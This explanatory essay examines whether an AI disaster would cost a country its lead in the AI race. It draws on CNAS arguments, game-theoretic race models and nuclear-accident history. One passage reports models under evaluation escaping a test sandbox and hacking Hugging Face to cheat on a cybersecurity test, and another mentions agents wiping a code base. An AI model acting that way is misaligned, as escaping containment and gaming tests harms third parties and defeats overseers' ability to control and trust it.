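# How a Major AI Incident Affects a Country's Position in the AI Race

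## The argument that an AI disaster would cost a country its lead

The "AI race" is the contest between countries, above all the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) and to gain economically and militarily from it. Most writing about the race is about who is moving faster, and less of it covers what a serious accident would do to the country that suffers one. In March 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, which makes the central claim that a single large disaster could "undermine public trust, stall innovation, and leave the United States trailing global competitors."

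According to the full essay in Just Security, most Americans are already more concerned than excited about AI, and a disaster in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure or biotechnology would turn that concern into demand for rules. Alarmed legislators would write restrictive ones, American companies would slow down, and China could "leapfrog" the United States in economic and military uses of AI. CNAS also expected a diplomatic loss, because the accident would discredit the American way of governing AI and leave European regulation and Chinese surveillance technology as the alternatives. The argument is modeled on nuclear power, which lost public support after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

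When the essay appeared, the Trump administration had just asked for a plan to secure American "AI dominance" and reportedly meant to dismiss 500 employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the US AI Safety Institute. CNAS wanted the government to keep those experts and set up a central system for reporting AI incidents. The essay was a case for safety aimed at people who care most about winning. Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) made the same case for CNAS that November in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, and added that a government with a well-rehearsed response could prevent the kind of panic that would set American AI back by years.

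By March 2026, AI executives were also worried about a Chernobyl-style disaster, according to a report in The Economist relayed by Futurism's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event Where Their Tech Causes a Horrific Catastrophe*. The article also included a comparison by Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, to the Hindenburg disaster, which ended interest in airships around the world. Wooldridge's fear differs from the fear that one country would lose its lead, because no country would have a lead to lose if AI were abandoned worldwide.

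### What counts as a major AI incident

A major AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, failure or misuse does serious harm, or comes close enough to doing so to change policy or public trust. Most AI failures are much less serious. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, collects recent cases, including AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that wiped a company's entire code base. This is a minor malfunction, because the loss falls on the firm that deployed the agent and legislatures do not respond.

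A near miss is harder to classify, because whether it counts as a major incident depends on politics as well as damage. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models and datasets, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (CNAS, 2026), by Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan, described the damage as limited: the models reached some internal datasets and service credentials, and Hugging Face revoked the credentials and patched the holes. Judged by the harm done, this was a near miss, but such an event can become a major incident if a government reacts by rewriting its rules or if customers stop trusting the product.

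Safety specialists set a lower threshold for what counts as an incident. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, points out that regulators in nuclear power, aviation and the life sciences count near misses as incidents. He proposes that AI developers write a "national security case", a structured argument that a system poses no unacceptable risk, before they release it, and then report any event that weakens a claim in that case. This definition suits an agency that wants to learn from small failures, but it is too broad for assessing a country's position in the AI race, because most of the events it covers would not lead a parliament to act or affect markets.

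Jackson offers a benchmark from ordinary software for harm that clearly counts as a major incident. In 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers across companies, infrastructure and air transport. The outage cost American firms more than $5 billion, and losses worldwide were about $13 billion. Almost anyone would call an outage on that scale a major incident if an AI agent caused it. Other incidents could be far worse. Ortega thinks the worst misuse of future systems could kill at least thousands of people within months. Even a country that lost thousands of people would still have an economy and an army, and it would still face rivals.

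The argument that an AI disaster would cost a country its lead applies only to disasters that the country survives. If an AI system killed most of humanity, it would make no sense to ask which country had fallen behind. Jackson also sets such catastrophes aside.

### Five races

To say that an incident costs a country its position, one has to say what the position consists of. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of RAND argued in 2025, in Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*, that the United States needs more than innovation to compete with China. In their own summary of that article, Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races. Jackson credits Joel Predd, also of RAND, with the same scheme and calls the whole thing a pentathlon:

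- The development of advanced AI, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could outthink the smartest humans. Kahl and Mitre gave American companies a narrow lead here, which they put down partly to US controls on chip exports.
- The adoption of AI across the economy. They saw the United States as strong in software and behind China in manufacturing, where China leads the world in installing industrial robots.
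- The global AI ecosystem, meaning whose chips, data centres and technical standards other countries use. David Sacks, as White House AI czar, defined winning as 80 per cent of the world on American technology. China has been offering subsidised, "good enough" systems to developing countries that American investors neglect.
- Military and intelligence use. Slow procurement holds the Pentagon back, in their view, while China's policy of fusing civilian and military industry speeds up the transfer of commercial technology.
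- The avoidance of large-scale AI disaster, which Kahl and Mitre call the race to the bottom.

The last item is a little different from the others. No country wins a race to the bottom, and a country that stays out of it can still suffer from a disaster that began elsewhere. The item belongs on the list because a country that handles AI risk badly does worse on the other four.

The two governments also give the races different weight. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* contrasts the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in one year with the $53 billion that Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, planned to spend over three. If computing power alone determined the outcome, the United States would have a decisive advantage. But according to Brookings, Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models and getting AI into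 use.

An AI disaster could set a country back in some parts of the AI race and leave its position in others unchanged. Suppose an AI agent that balances load for an American grid operator misreads a sensor fault and cuts power to three states for four days, and dozens of people die. Utilities and hospitals switch their agents off, state regulators forbid new ones, and insurers refuse to cover them. The United States loses ground in economic adoption, perhaps a year of it in the affected industries. It probably loses some ground in the global ecosystem too, because foreign utilities that were about to buy the same product look at other suppliers. But the laboratories in California keep training models as before, since no new rule applies to them, and the United States keeps its lead in advanced AI.

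### Leads and setbacks in months

Analysts usually state a lead in the development race as the number of months between one country's best model reaching a given level of capability and the other country's best model doing the same. Kahl and Mitre had this measure in mind when they wrote that China's top models were "only months behind". It covers the frontier (the most capable models in existence at a given time) and leaves out adoption, exports and military use. It also usually relies on public models. Scanlon and Egan report that in early 2026 the models companies used internally were about two months ahead of those they had released, which is a large difference when the lead is only a few months.

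An incident changes the lead through the setback it causes, which is the months of development or adoption that a country loses. The arithmetic is simple:

new lead = old lead − setback at home + setback of the rival

Suppose a country leads its rival by seven months and an incident delays it by four (both figures are invented). If the incident does not delay the rival, the lead shrinks to three months. This is a one-sided shock. In a shared shock, the incident delays the rival too. If it delays both countries by four months, the lead stays at seven, although both have less advanced AI than they would have had. If it delays the rival by only one month, the lead shrinks to four. In this example, the leader would fall behind only if its delay exceeded the rival's by more than seven months.

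The location of an accident does not determine which kind of shock it is. A software agent that goes out of control in Texas can damage computers in Shenzhen. Fear also spreads across borders. In July 2026, the Polish technology site Spider's Web reported in *Boją się katastrofy AI. Mówią o "momencie Czarnobyla"* that researchers on both sides of the Pacific were warning of an AI Chernobyl. But *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing has dismissed some of the recent warnings as "fearmongering" and sees the calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. A government that takes that view of an American accident has little reason to slow its own companies down.

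### The four premises

With these terms in place, the CNAS claim and its relatives come apart into four premises.

1. Racing makes incidents likelier. A developer that fears coming second has a reason to test less and release sooner. CNAS (2019) had already warned that the mere perception of a race would prompt every country to rush out unsafe AI. Kahl and Mitre think the rush tempts both sides to cut corners on safety, and Miles Brundage called his chapter in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster". Against this, Jackson borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents": complex systems with tightly connected parts fail sooner or later whatever precautions people take, so a country that declined to race would have incidents as well.

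2. An incident slows the country where it happens. The delay can come from new law, from customers who walk away, or from companies that stop work to find out what went wrong. But the backlash may depend less on the accident than on how well the government deals with it, which is why Egan and colleagues put so much weight on rehearsal.

3. The incident slows that country more than its rivals. American companies answer to American voters, courts and customers, and an accident at home would anger all of these at once, while a Chinese laboratory answers to none of them. The trouble is that CNAS's own evidence points the other way, since the 72 per cent fall in reactor construction that it associates with Three Mile Island is a figure for the whole world.

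4. The country does not recover the lost ground. Behind this lies an expectation that Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also writing for RAND, identify as the driver of an all-out race: that the first state to reach AGI will enjoy an overwhelming and enduring advantage over its rivals, in which case a few months lost at the wrong moment could decide the matter for good. Critics of the race picture, such as Jeffrey Ding in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) and Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, deny that the competition is a sprint to a finish line, and without such a line a country that has fallen behind can catch up.

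The conclusion that an incident costs a country its lead for good needs premises 2, 3 and 4 to all hold, so it can be doubtful even if each premise is likely. If premise 2 has an 80 per cent chance of being true, and premises 3 and 4 each have an 80 per cent chance provided the ones before them hold, the chance that all three hold is about 51 per cent. Nearly all of CNAS's evidence, the polls and the nuclear history, supports the premise that an accident slows the country down. The essay offers little support for the premise that rivals slow down less, beyond the remark that China could leapfrog.

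The argument also needs the premise about racing. An accident could lose a country its lead even if the premise were false, but slowing down would then do little to prevent the accident. If the premise is true, haste itself puts the lead at risk, and a country may do better in the race by taking more care. Whether it does depends on how much lead the precautions save compared with the time they take, which the CNAS essay doesn't consider. Suppose a round of extra testing takes one month and cuts the chance of a major incident from 30 to 15 per cent, and the incident would set the country back ten months. If the rival would lose no time, the testing saves a month and a half of lead on average, so it is worth doing for competitive reasons alone. If the same incident would set the rival back eight months, the leader would lose only two months of its lead, and the testing saves about nine days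 on average. A government that cared only about its lead would then skip the testing, even though the incident would do its victims just as much harm.

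## Why racing makes safety lapses likelier, and who pays for them

A government deciding whether to risk its lead for a month of extra testing also has to guess how its rival will use that month. Economists and AI researchers study such choices with race models, which describe mathematically how competitors choose between speed and safety when each knows the others face the same choice. Much of the theoretical support for the first premise, that racing makes incidents more likely, comes from these models. That support holds only under certain conditions, and it depends heavily on who bears the damage when a hasty developer has an accident.

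### A disaster that ruins everyone

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winning AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

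A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

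Suppose there are two teams and both capabilities are public. The leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. It then wins, and its AI works with a probability just under s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower gets s(1 − e). Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

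s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing first place, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. The teams' choices then form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader takes every precaution. The leader wins in all of these cases, so the threat of being overtaken is enough to make it careless. The useful result is that the risk of disaster rises as the lead narrows and enmity grows. The percentages are not forecasts, because the scale that sets a unit of skill equal to a unit of safety is arbitrary.

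Suppose a smaller accident, of a kind the model leaves out, halves the gap from 0.2 to 0.1. Under the formula, the leader's safety at full enmity would also fall from 0.2 to 0.1. A country whose lead had shrunk because of an accident would then have a reason to be less careful the next time, though its voters or regulators might prevent that.

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens with more teams and with less information. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a number µ, which measures how much skill counts compared with corner-cutting. In their no-information case a team doesn't know anyone's capability, including its own. If such a team lowers its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. Against this, it would have won one time in n anyway (n is the number of teams), and those wins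 are now riskier, which costs it x/n. Gain and cost balance at s = µ/(en), again with a cap of 1. With µ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger, both when teams know nothing about capabilities and when capabilities are public. A team that knows nothing expects to win less often in a larger field, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier. When capabilities are public, danger rises because the two most capable teams in a large field tend to be closely matched. An exception arises when each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for a lot, because then only weak teams take risks, and a large field seldom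 has a weak winner. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which also finds that splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed.

Less intuitively, more information can increase risk. Two half-hostile teams that know nothing take full precautions, but the same teams run a 42 per cent risk once they can see each other's capabilities. A team that knows its rival is just behind has a clearer reason to skimp on precautions than a team that knows nothing.

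In this model, a disaster gives every team a payoff of 0, including the teams that took every precaution. The model can therefore support the premise that racing makes incidents more likely, but no accident in it could move a country from first place to second.

### A setback for the careless team alone

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which an unsafe team can lose its gains while its rival survives. Two teams need W rounds of work to reach supremacy in some field of AI and win a prize B. In each round, a market also pays a smaller benefit b, which the teams share in proportion to their speed. A safe team pays for precautions every round and works at speed 1. An unsafe team skips them and works at a higher speed v, so it finishes in W/v rounds. With probability p, a team that is always unsafe suffers a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.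 If others discover a team's unsafe work in any round, that team earns nothing from the market that round.

When the prize is large and near, the market income hardly matters and the average payoffs per round come down to this:

- If both teams are safe, each gets B/(2W).
- If both are unsafe, each gets (1 − p)vB/(2W).
- If one is unsafe and the other safe, the unsafe team gets (1 − p)vB/W and the safe team gets almost nothing.

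Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when p is greater than 1 − 1/v, but teams won't necessarily play safe under that condition. Han and colleagues modelled a population of 100 teams that tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Safe play tends to spread only if it earns more against an opponent who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which requires p to be greater than 1 − 1/(3v). The 3 arises because an unsafe team wins a whole prize against a safe opponent and half a prize against an unsafe one, for a total of one and a half prizes, while a safe team's total is half a prize.

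When the risk of a setback is between the two thresholds, unsafe play spreads even though everyone would be better off playing safe. If unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 94 per cent, because a large group is more likely to include at least one team that cuts corners and wins. A team that starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move does no better in a short race, because the unsafe rival is already ahead by the time the team retaliates.

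One of the paper's own cases has a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 rounds, a market benefit of 4 per round, a safety cost of 1 and an even chance of discovery. The payoffs per round are then:

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Setback risk 60% | Setback risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 51 | 51 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 60.5 | 15.1 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 30.6 | 7.7 |

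At a risk of 60 per cent, each team earns more by being unsafe, whatever the other does, so each ends up with 30.6 instead of the 51 it would have earned had both been safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. At 90 per cent, a team no longer gains by being unsafe against a safe rival, and the population settles on safe play. The 50 per cent chance of being discovered makes little difference in either case, because it costs an unsafe team at most 1.2 units of market income per round, while the prize is worth 100 per round. A fine or some lost sales therefore wouldn't restrain a team that believed it was close to winning.

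The model's weak point, when applied to a contest between countries, is that a safe team gets 1.8 whether or not its unsafe rival is wiped out. If the rival fails, the prize disappears, so the model leaves out the case that worries CNAS, in which an accident gives the prize to the other side.

Changing that one rule changes the result a great deal. Suppose the surviving team collects the whole prize and two unsafe teams fail independently (a variation that Han and colleagues do not consider). At a risk of 60 per cent, a safe team with an unsafe rival then earns 61.8 per round, while two unsafe teams earn 48.6 each, so safety becomes the better response to an unsafe rival. Unsafe play now spreads only up to a risk of about 59 per cent, down from 78. Over nearly all of that range, the two teams would choose to be unsafe even if they could sign a binding agreement, so rivalry no longer explains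 their choice.

The premise that racing makes incidents more likely is in tension with the premise that a country's rival gains from them. If an accident in one country lets its rival win the race, each country has a selfish reason to be careful. A government that fully accepted the CNAS argument would be less inclined to cut corners on safety, which is presumably what CNAS hoped for.

But this reasoning holds only when the risk of an accident is high. In the original model, when the risk is below 33 per cent, rushing maximises even the two teams' combined payoff. Han and colleagues measure welfare as the teams' average payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone else injured in an accident. A real society might well refuse a 20 per cent risk that both of its leading developers would accept.

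The paper's supplement also covers the case where a setback takes away some fraction of the safe rival's earnings too. In a short race this changes almost nothing, because a safe team that loses the race has little to lose anyway. In a long race, where the prize is far off and teams depend on market income, sharing the damage makes unsafe play more common, because playing safe no longer protects a team's earnings.

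### Laggards, and safety research that backfires

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a wider gap between competitors can make the race more dangerous, depending on what the country behind is able to do, whereas in the public-information model of Armstrong and colleagues it never does. The 2022 paper models two states competing to be the first to use a risky technology for strategic advantage. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both −1. Enmity, e, is between 0 and 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

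The laggard waits if enmity is moderate or if it is too far behind to have much hope. The danger then rises when it catches up. But a capable laggard that hates its rival will gamble on technology it barely understands, because it expects to lose otherwise. If it draws level, it becomes more careful, since it can get the same performance at less risk. The leader may also move early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. The two models differ because a laggard that acts today has some chance of winning outright in this model, while the laggard in Armstrong and colleagues' model never wins in equilibrium.

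A country that an accident has just pushed into second place would fit the description of the dangerous laggard fairly well. It would still have its engineers and chips, and it would be desperate to regain its position. A second accident might then be more likely than the first, unless the backlash at home kept the country from acting hastily.

There is some experimental evidence that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which people raced for a prize and each player carried their own setback risk. A safe move took a player one step forward and an unsafe move one and a half. The race ended after a number of rounds unknown to the players. The leader won the prize but could then lose everything, with a probability that rose with the number of unsafe moves they had made. Unsafe moves were associated with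 falling behind, and strongly associated with an unsafe move by the rival in the previous round. Players who faced a maximum setback risk of 60 or 90 per cent were slightly more careful than the comparison group, but the difference could not be distinguished from zero. This casts doubt on the idea that the prospect of a private loss will restrain a racer, although a cabinet or company board has more advisers and more time than a player in an experiment. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested language models in the same game and found that their strategies were more extreme than those of the human players.

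Stafford and colleagues also find risk compensation, the tendency to take more risk when a technology becomes safer. In a numerical example from a preliminary version of the paper, they set enmity at 0.3 and varied the chance that a state causes a disaster each time it uses the most powerful version of the technology it has. When that chance is above about 20 per cent, both states can hold back from using that version. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard still waits, but states that have drawn level use it. Below 17 per cent, states use it at every stage. A research advance that lowers the risk of a single use from 21 to 16 per cent can therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster. Any further advance reduces the danger, because the states are already using the technology as recklessly as they can.

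At higher enmity, states use the dangerous version even when it is very risky, so a safety improvement is more likely to help. Oddly, this means safety research helps most reliably between bitter enemies. The figures come from one set of invented parameters and describe the least risky equilibrium at each point, so they show only that the effect is possible. But it is easy to imagine in a company, where a developer that has just halved an agent's failure rate will want to give it access to more systems.

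Stafford and colleagues also tried a version in which the damage falls mainly on the state that used the technology. Both findings still hold. States no longer have to act early to prevent a rival's disaster, but the fear of losing still drives them to take risks both would prefer to avoid. As a real example of such damage, they cite American military aviation in the Second World War, when the rush from biplanes to jets led to more than 15,000 deaths in accidents on American soil. The United States carried on, presumably because it thought defeat would be worse.

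### Shared danger in recent models

Several models from 2025 and 2026 again assume a disaster that hits everyone, but they differ on whether fear of it would restrain the competitors. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continuously choose their speed, from a complete pause to a full sprint, while safety knowledge improves at its own rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Higher risk, faster safety progress and greater patience all make the firms more likely to keep to a moderate pace. But racing remains a possible outcome even if safety improves almost as fast as a sprinting firm does. According to a footnote, the results might also apply to the United States and China.

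*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model too, waiting makes the technology safer, but a state that waits may find that its rival has already moved, so the risk of a shared catastrophe may deter neither. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a state a payoff of 1 for a safe victory and less for a rival's safe victory, much as Armstrong and colleagues did, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to want a moratorium. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing raises the racer's own risks and makes its opponents more likely to race. The most important factor is how much worse a disaster is than defeat. If a government thinks they are about equally bad, hardly any level of shared danger will stop it from racing.

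In such models, a near miss could count as evidence that the danger is greater than the players had thought. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, higher risk favours a slower pace, so an incident that convinced both sides the risk was higher should slow them both down. If it convinced only one side, that side would face a rival that still saw strong reason to race.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) comes closest to describing a country's competitive position. In its model, a state's payoff is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how much the state cares about relative strength. Suppose an accident reduces a country's capability by 4 units. If the rival loses nothing, the country's payoff falls by 4. If the rival also loses 4 units, the country's payoff falls by 2 when ψ is 0.5 and doesn't fall at all when ψ is 1.

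Rivalry is only one source of haste. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the pressure to race into impatience for returns, the danger that a developer ignores because it falls on others, and the contest for the prize. A company with no competitors would still be impatient and would still ignore some of the harm to outsiders. Ending the contest with China would therefore leave American developers with some of their reasons to skimp on safety.

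### What the models assume about countries

All of these models treat each competitor as one decision-maker, which fits a company fairly well but a country badly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes the current arrangement as a "light-touch" world, in which private companies develop AI and the government intervenes little. Companies therefore decide how much to test, even though the whole country bears the consequences.

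The United States may lose its lead because of an accident that does little harm to the company responsible, which largely removes the conflict between the first premise and the third. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the risk of an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island is largely collective, because the whole industry shares one reputation. If five American companies of equal size suffer equally from the backlash against one of them, the careless company bears only a fifth of the country's loss. Racing between companies can then make accidents more likely even though the country would gain from more care.

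Companies do have some private reasons for caution. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent expected developers to avoid an AI Three Mile Island because they fear the public and regulators. Another raised their scores for competitive dynamics after concluding that corner-cutting could lead to quite severe harm. Both can be right, because a company that bears only a fifth of a large loss still has a reason to avoid it, but a weaker one than if it bore the whole loss.

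The models' results also depend on a prize worth hurrying for. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this literature, notes that most existing models assume a winner-takes-all race and that AI development need not follow that pattern. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, doubts that the United States could soon build an AI that made its lead permanent, noting that it failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents. Without a large prize close at hand, the contest resembles the long race modelled by Han and colleagues, in which extra speed brings little and safe play usually prevails. The premise that a country never recovers lost ground also depends on the race having a finish line, so evidence against one weakens both premises.

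It is also unclear whether China is competing for that prize. As of early 2025, according to Mateusz, the Chinese leadership had not said it wanted AI for world domination and seemed mostly interested in particular applications. An American crash programme could change that. Whether China is racing may not matter much for the safety of American systems, because a front-runner that wrongly believes a rival is close behind will skimp on precautions just as it would if the rival really were close.

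Such mistakes are easy to make because nobody measures the gap well. Barnett and Scher list measuring the American lead among their open questions. Race models differ on whether this ignorance helps. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when they know nothing, while in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* hidden capabilities make a moderate pace harder to sustain. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so knowledge only helps them see when skimping on safety would be to their advantage. Firms that choose repeatedly can each hold back on the condition that the other does too, but only if they can observe each other. Secrecy may therefore make rivals safer when they are simply competing, but undermine any attempt at mutual restraint.

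Another doubtful assumption is that a careful developer has no accidents. Total safety means zero risk in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, and a team that always plays safe never has a setback in that of Han and colleagues. Under Perrow's theory of normal accidents, complex systems cannot be made accident-free. If safe teams also lost everything one time in five, the range of risk in which unsafe play spreads against the teams' common interest would move up from 33–78 per cent to about 47–82 per cent. Playing safe would still have some value, but unsafe play would have to be more dangerous before teams chose safety.

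Public trust is missing as well. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) traces how nations build up AI power and discusses limits on growth such as electricity, water, infrastructure and skilled workers. Han and colleagues mention that trust could lengthen the race, but leave it for later work. In their numerical example, an unsafe team needs 67 rounds to finish and a safe one needs 100. If an accident turned the public against the unsafe team without wiping it out, the backlash would have to delay that team by more than 33 rounds for the safe team to win. If the backlash delayed both teams equally, the unsafe team would still win.

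## What accidents did to national leads in earlier technologies

Race models leave out voters, courts and insurers, so evidence on how far an accident sets a country back, and whether the country recovers, has to come from technologies that have already had disasters. CNAS relied on nuclear power, which has by far the best data. But countries built reactors mostly for their own grids, so an accident in one country sent few customers to another. Aircraft makers and launch companies compete with foreign rivals for the same customers, so their accidents are better evidence on whether a country's lead would pass straight to a competitor.

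### Where the nuclear figures come from

According to the Just Security essay, reactor construction fell 72 per cent after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, and countries were over 90 per cent less likely to build nuclear plants after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine. The essay cites "statistical analysis" without naming the analyst, who was probably the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann. His *Splitting Atoms* (2012) examines reactor construction in 129 countries from 1965 to 2000 and finds that major accidents substantially reduce the probability that a country builds. The abstract gives no percentages, so the attribution to Fuhrmann is only a good guess.

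For *Nuclear Inertia*, Fuhrmann (2011) recorded the place and date of every nuclear power plant built in those years and nearly 75 accidents, along with each country's wealth, energy security and energy production capacity. According to *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei 2013), Fuhrmann used a logit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event. If the 72 per cent comes from such a model, it is a fall in a country's chance of starting a plant, not in the number of reactors built. A country with a 10 per cent chance of starting a plant in a given year would then have had a 2.8 per cent chance after Three Mile Island.

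A model like this can't easily separate the effect of an accident from the effects of other changes at about the same time. American interest rates reached about 20 per cent within two years of Three Mile Island, so a variable that marks the years after 1979 will include some of the effect of expensive credit unless the model also controls for interest rates. A yes-or-no outcome also doesn't distinguish a country that starts one reactor from a country that starts ten.

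Accidents cut reactor construction most in democracies and in countries that had not yet invested in nuclear energy. The United States was a democracy, so this finding suggests a large effect there, but it also had more reactors than any other country, which suggests a small one. In the AI race, both leading countries have already invested heavily, and only one is a democracy.

Csereklyei herself got a different result for Three Mile Island. She modelled how much reactor capacity 31 countries started building each year from 1965 to 2009, controlling for energy consumption and the previous year's construction. In her worldwide model, the effect of Three Mile Island is close to zero and not statistically significant. The worldwide trend had already begun to weaken in 1976 and 1977, before the accident. Chernobyl's effect is clear. Her coefficients imply that construction starts were 40 to 55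 per cent lower in the first year, though this estimate is very rough because in most years most countries started nothing.

The two studies cover much the same history but disagree about whether the 1979 accident slowed reactor construction worldwide. Fuhrmann's sample includes about a hundred countries that Csereklyei's leaves out, most of which never built a reactor. The accident may well have deterred newcomers without much affecting the countries that were already building. If so, the 72 per cent figure is weak evidence about the few countries competing for the lead.

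For the United States alone, Csereklyei does find a strong negative effect of Three Mile Island that lasts until her data end in 2009. This would support CNAS, but the method is shaky. For each country she ran 30,504 regressions, one for each combination of possible durations for the effects of three accidents, and kept the best fit. The same procedure implies that Three Mile Island boosted reactor construction in Hungary and Sweden, and she calls some of the country results highly questionable. The method also cannot separate the effect of the accident from any other reason why American utilities stopped building in 1979 and did not start again for about 30 years.

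### The American slump that began before the accident

The fall in American reactor orders had many causes besides the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Jonathan Koomey and Nate Hultman examined the records of individual American reactors in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause ...?* (2011). Utilities placed their last order in 1978, the year before the accident, and later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. About 40 per cent of all cancellations came before 1979. The Fraser Institute's *Going Nuclear* blames Three Mile Island for the fall in orders from 41 in 1973 to none, but judging by these dates, nearly all of that fall came before the accident.

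The main cause was weak demand. Until the early 1970s, American electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year, which doubles it in ten years. After the oil shocks, growth fell to about 3 per cent, which adds only a third in the same time. Utilities that had ordered reactors to meet the demand they expected ten years ahead no longer needed them. According to Koomey and Hultman, utilities normally keep 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than their peak load requires, but by 1975 they had 35 per cent more. The margin stayed at 30 per cent or above until at least 1984.

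Costs were rising at the same time. Companies had started building some reactors with as little as a tenth of the design complete, then had to change plans halfway through. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) dates the surge in American safety requirements and licensing times to about 1970, nine years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Even the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, in *Fukushima further "explodes the myth" of "nuclear renaissance"*, cites the view of Vermont Law School analyst Mark Cooper that costs were already soaring before the accident, which then made them rise faster. France, Germany and Britain also had cost overruns and delays, without any comparable accident.

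Poberejsky and Gex (2024) make the best case for the other side in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*. They accept the 40 per cent figure, which Hultman and Koomey (2013) repeated in *Three Mile Island*, but look at what kind of project the utilities gave up. Before the accident, utilities had abandoned only three reactors after construction had begun, but between 1980 and 1984 they abandoned 32. Writing off a half-built reactor is far more expensive than cancelling an order, so something had changed. Some of this was surely due to the surplus of power stations and the record interest rates, which were at their worst in those years. But the rules written after the accident also fell hardest on unfinished plants, as Koomey and Hultman agree.

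Poberejsky and Gex then estimate that the United States ended up with about 200 fewer reactors than it would have had without the accident. They use a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match American reactor construction before 1979, and take construction in that mix after 1979 as what the United States would have built. This is the only estimate among these studies that compares the country with its peers, a comparison necessary to show that it lost a lead.

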